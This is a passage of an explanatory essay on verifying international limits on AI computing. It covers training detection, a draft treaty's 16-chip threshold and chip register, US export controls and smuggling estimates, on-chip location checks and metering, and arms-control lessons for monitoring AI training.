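Electricity use offers a little more information, because large training runs draw high power steadily for long periods. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can look similar, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Software using data from inside a computing cluster has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the operators had no reason to hide anything. Recognising training also does not reveal what the model will be able to do.

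AI data centres therefore fit awkwardly into Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, because the building is easy to distinguish from other buildings but a harmful use of it is almost impossible to distinguish from a lawful one. Companies, scientists and armies may also share the same chips, so an inspection could reveal much that no treaty covers.

### Sixteen chips and a million

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written one of the most detailed draft treaties on AI computing. It aims to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, which they fear would cause human extinction. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

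To enforce this, it would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. A single cabinet of newer Nvidia chips, the GB200 NVL72, already exceeds the limit. Colossus 2 exceeds it many times over:

1,112,000 ÷ 16 = 69,500

The time needed for a forbidden training run shows why so small a group still matters. In practice, an H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, so N of them would reach 10²⁴ in about

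10²⁴ ÷ (N × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹ ÷ N seconds

That would take about two years on 16 chips and 15 minutes on all of Colossus 2, although no real run would use the whole site so efficiently. The limit would make a forbidden run on undeclared chips very slow without affecting hobbyists.

Satellite monitoring cannot enforce a limit that low, because sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger, and could fit in any office. Scher and colleagues rated how useful different methods would be for checking another country's chips. The table shows some of their ratings by the number of H100s (or equivalent chips) in one group.

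| | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite and aerial images** | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |
| **Power monitoring** | Very useful | Very useful | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| **Inspections** | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| **Mandatory reporting** | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
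| **Sales and supply records** | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

The draft therefore relies on a chip register and inspections, in a system that resembles nuclear safeguards for uranium. Within 120 days, each country would have to list the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and then update the list at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would compare the register with sales records and stay at the declared sites to check how the chips were being used.

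The ratings are the authors' judgements, and they admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They also accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. Many people who worry about AI would reject the ban, but governments negotiating a milder treaty would still have to decide what size of site to cover. If it covered only sites with 10,000 chips or more, they could do much of the checking from the air, but the treaty would leave out all smaller sites.

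### Controls on selling and renting chips

No treaty limits AI chips, so the main controls are American export rules. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

These rules had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia (ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). It also requires licences for five more countries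 (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and run the finished models abroad.

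Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but enforcing the new rule depends on digital records of who is logging in to a data centre, and only the private company that runs it has those. Like a DNA supplier, the company has to find out who its customers are and whether they are acting for someone else.

Washington has also moved to loosen its controls. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The administration was still divided over foreign chip sales when it issued the November rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

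### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, that is enough power for roughly a million H100s, the top of the earlier range.

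Outsiders cannot easily check such figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model of data centres to companies and does not publish it. Ansari cites an older view that relatively few chips have been diverted. That view would be hard to maintain if the new estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is right, since the largest AI data centre in the world uses less than that.

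Court cases account for far fewer chips than the smuggling estimates, but the evidence is stronger. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they had illegally exported or tried to export. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or 5% of even the lower smuggling estimate.

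Other cases are still open. In 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought many Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into firms they suspected of diverting chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are now examining whether officials mishandled the investigation. Neither inquiry shows that Megaspeed broke the law, but the length of the case shows how slowly paperwork can reveal where chips went.

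Export controls on AI chips have probably slowed China's access to computing power without stopping it, as nuclear export controls did with earlier buyers. They work best while only a few companies make the chips, and they will become less effective as Chinese production improves.

### Checks built into the chips

Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is now. Engineers have proposed that the chip itself could help to answer this. A trusted computer would send it a coded question that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds proves that the chip is no farther away than

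½ × 300,000 km/s × t

If a chip replies to a trusted computer within a hundredth of a second, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. Using several trusted computers in different places could narrow down the chip's location. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays could also cause it.

Ansari's April 2026 survey describes location checks on chips as practical in the near future and cites an estimate that a system for them would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton proposed a law requiring such checks for exported chips. The checks would help show that a chip sold to Malaysia was still there, but not who was using it or what for.

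More ambitious designs would have the chip count its own operations and report them, as an electricity meter does. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its work, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point readiness scale, and gives some more than one rating because simple versions are closer to use than secure ones.

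| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Usable now** | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| **Near-term** | Location checks in software, a chip register, identity checks on cloud customers |
| **Needs research** | Metering inside the chip, mathematical proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| **Speculative** | Training runs that start only when several governments approve with digital keys |

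The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mainly in the lower half. Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have it. Chipmaking may spread to more countries during those five and a half to eight years.

Ansari argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough that tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find, as with the IAEA's seals. That standard is more realistic, but it again requires inspectors to enter the building. Remote off-switches also raise a political problem, since few countries would want to depend on chips that a foreign government could disable.

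### Withdrawing a model by export order

Governments can also try to control the finished model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. An executive order that month had said that government access to new models was voluntary and that no licence was required. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

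The order could take effect quickly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, which also lets the company watch for hackers among its users. Officials knew which company to contact and did not need to find a building or stop a shipment. A similar order would achieve much less against a model that people had already downloaded.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have required intrusive inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

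Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this episode to examine a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance. No scientist had calculated that three or seven was the right number. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept. Daley takes three warnings from the history of arms control:

- The evidence that proves compliance also contains secrets. To check a training run, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.
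- Better monitoring can mean better spying. An analyst could combine harmless-looking reports with hiring, power use and satellite images to work out a laboratory's plans. A country also has to consider what future AI might learn from reports that its rival has stored.
- Technology cannot settle how much certainty is enough. In the test ban debate, opponents stressed the most pessimistic assumptions about how well a state could hide a test, while supporters stressed how difficult hiding one would be. Both made real technical arguments, but the decision was political.

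Coe and Vaynman give the first warning, that there is a trade-off between proof and secrecy. Daley adds that the three problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its behaviour. Opponents of the deal can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI may speed up this cycle because it helps monitors find both violations and secrets.

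Daley would slow this cycle by designing monitoring systems that release only the answer to the agreed question, and by letting the inspected country check the data they collected. Scientists from both sides should also test the systems together before politicians take fixed positions. An international group of seismologists and other experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but the work took two decades.

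The proposal depends on both countries wanting to avoid surprise. If one country believed that a short lead in AI would give it lasting dominance, it would have little reason to warn its rival, no matter how well the monitoring protected its secrets.

### The case that verification is feasible

The nuclear record also gives some grounds for optimism. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the systems for checking treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Russian arsenals, and on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failures, though weaker, earlier systems did fail, most notably in Iraq.

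Baker then takes the likely objections to checking AI chips and asks whether states overcame similar ones in the nuclear case:

- On secrecy, nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
- On cost, rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.
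- On the lack of precedent, the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The two superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they moved on to long-range ones.

Baker thinks verification would become manageable if engineers first developed secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also need to start a limited system they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

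The record of "no known major failure" offers limited reassurance, because it leaves out any violation that nobody found and there were only a few known attempts to cheat. Nuclear inspectors also had physical evidence that data centre inspectors would lack. Still, Baker's history shows that rival states have accepted intrusive checks several times.

Baker and Daley disagree less than they first seem to, since both think monitoring must protect secrets and want governments to prepare before they negotiate. That preparation has been slow. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure checks inside chips since a study the year before, and in 2026 Ansari described metering as still at the research stage. A limited agreement could begin without these tools, using declarations, sales records and inspections, but its parties would have to accept much more doubt about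 what the chips were doing.

### What a count of chips misses

Even a perfect register would record only computing power, which is a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years. A fixed limit on training computation would therefore allow more capable models every year.

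Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually apply to computers ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into better training methods, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. This research would also be harder to monitor than chips, since much of it consists of people thinking and writing code.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, by training it further on particular tasks or by letting it calculate for longer before it answers. The second method needs no new training run, so monitoring that counts only training would miss the improvement. Daley accepts this but still considers large training runs a useful warning sign for now, because they need a lot of chips and power and can be noticed before the model is finished.

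Running one copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. The proposed treaty would leave a group of 16 H100s unmonitored, and a group that size could run many capable models.
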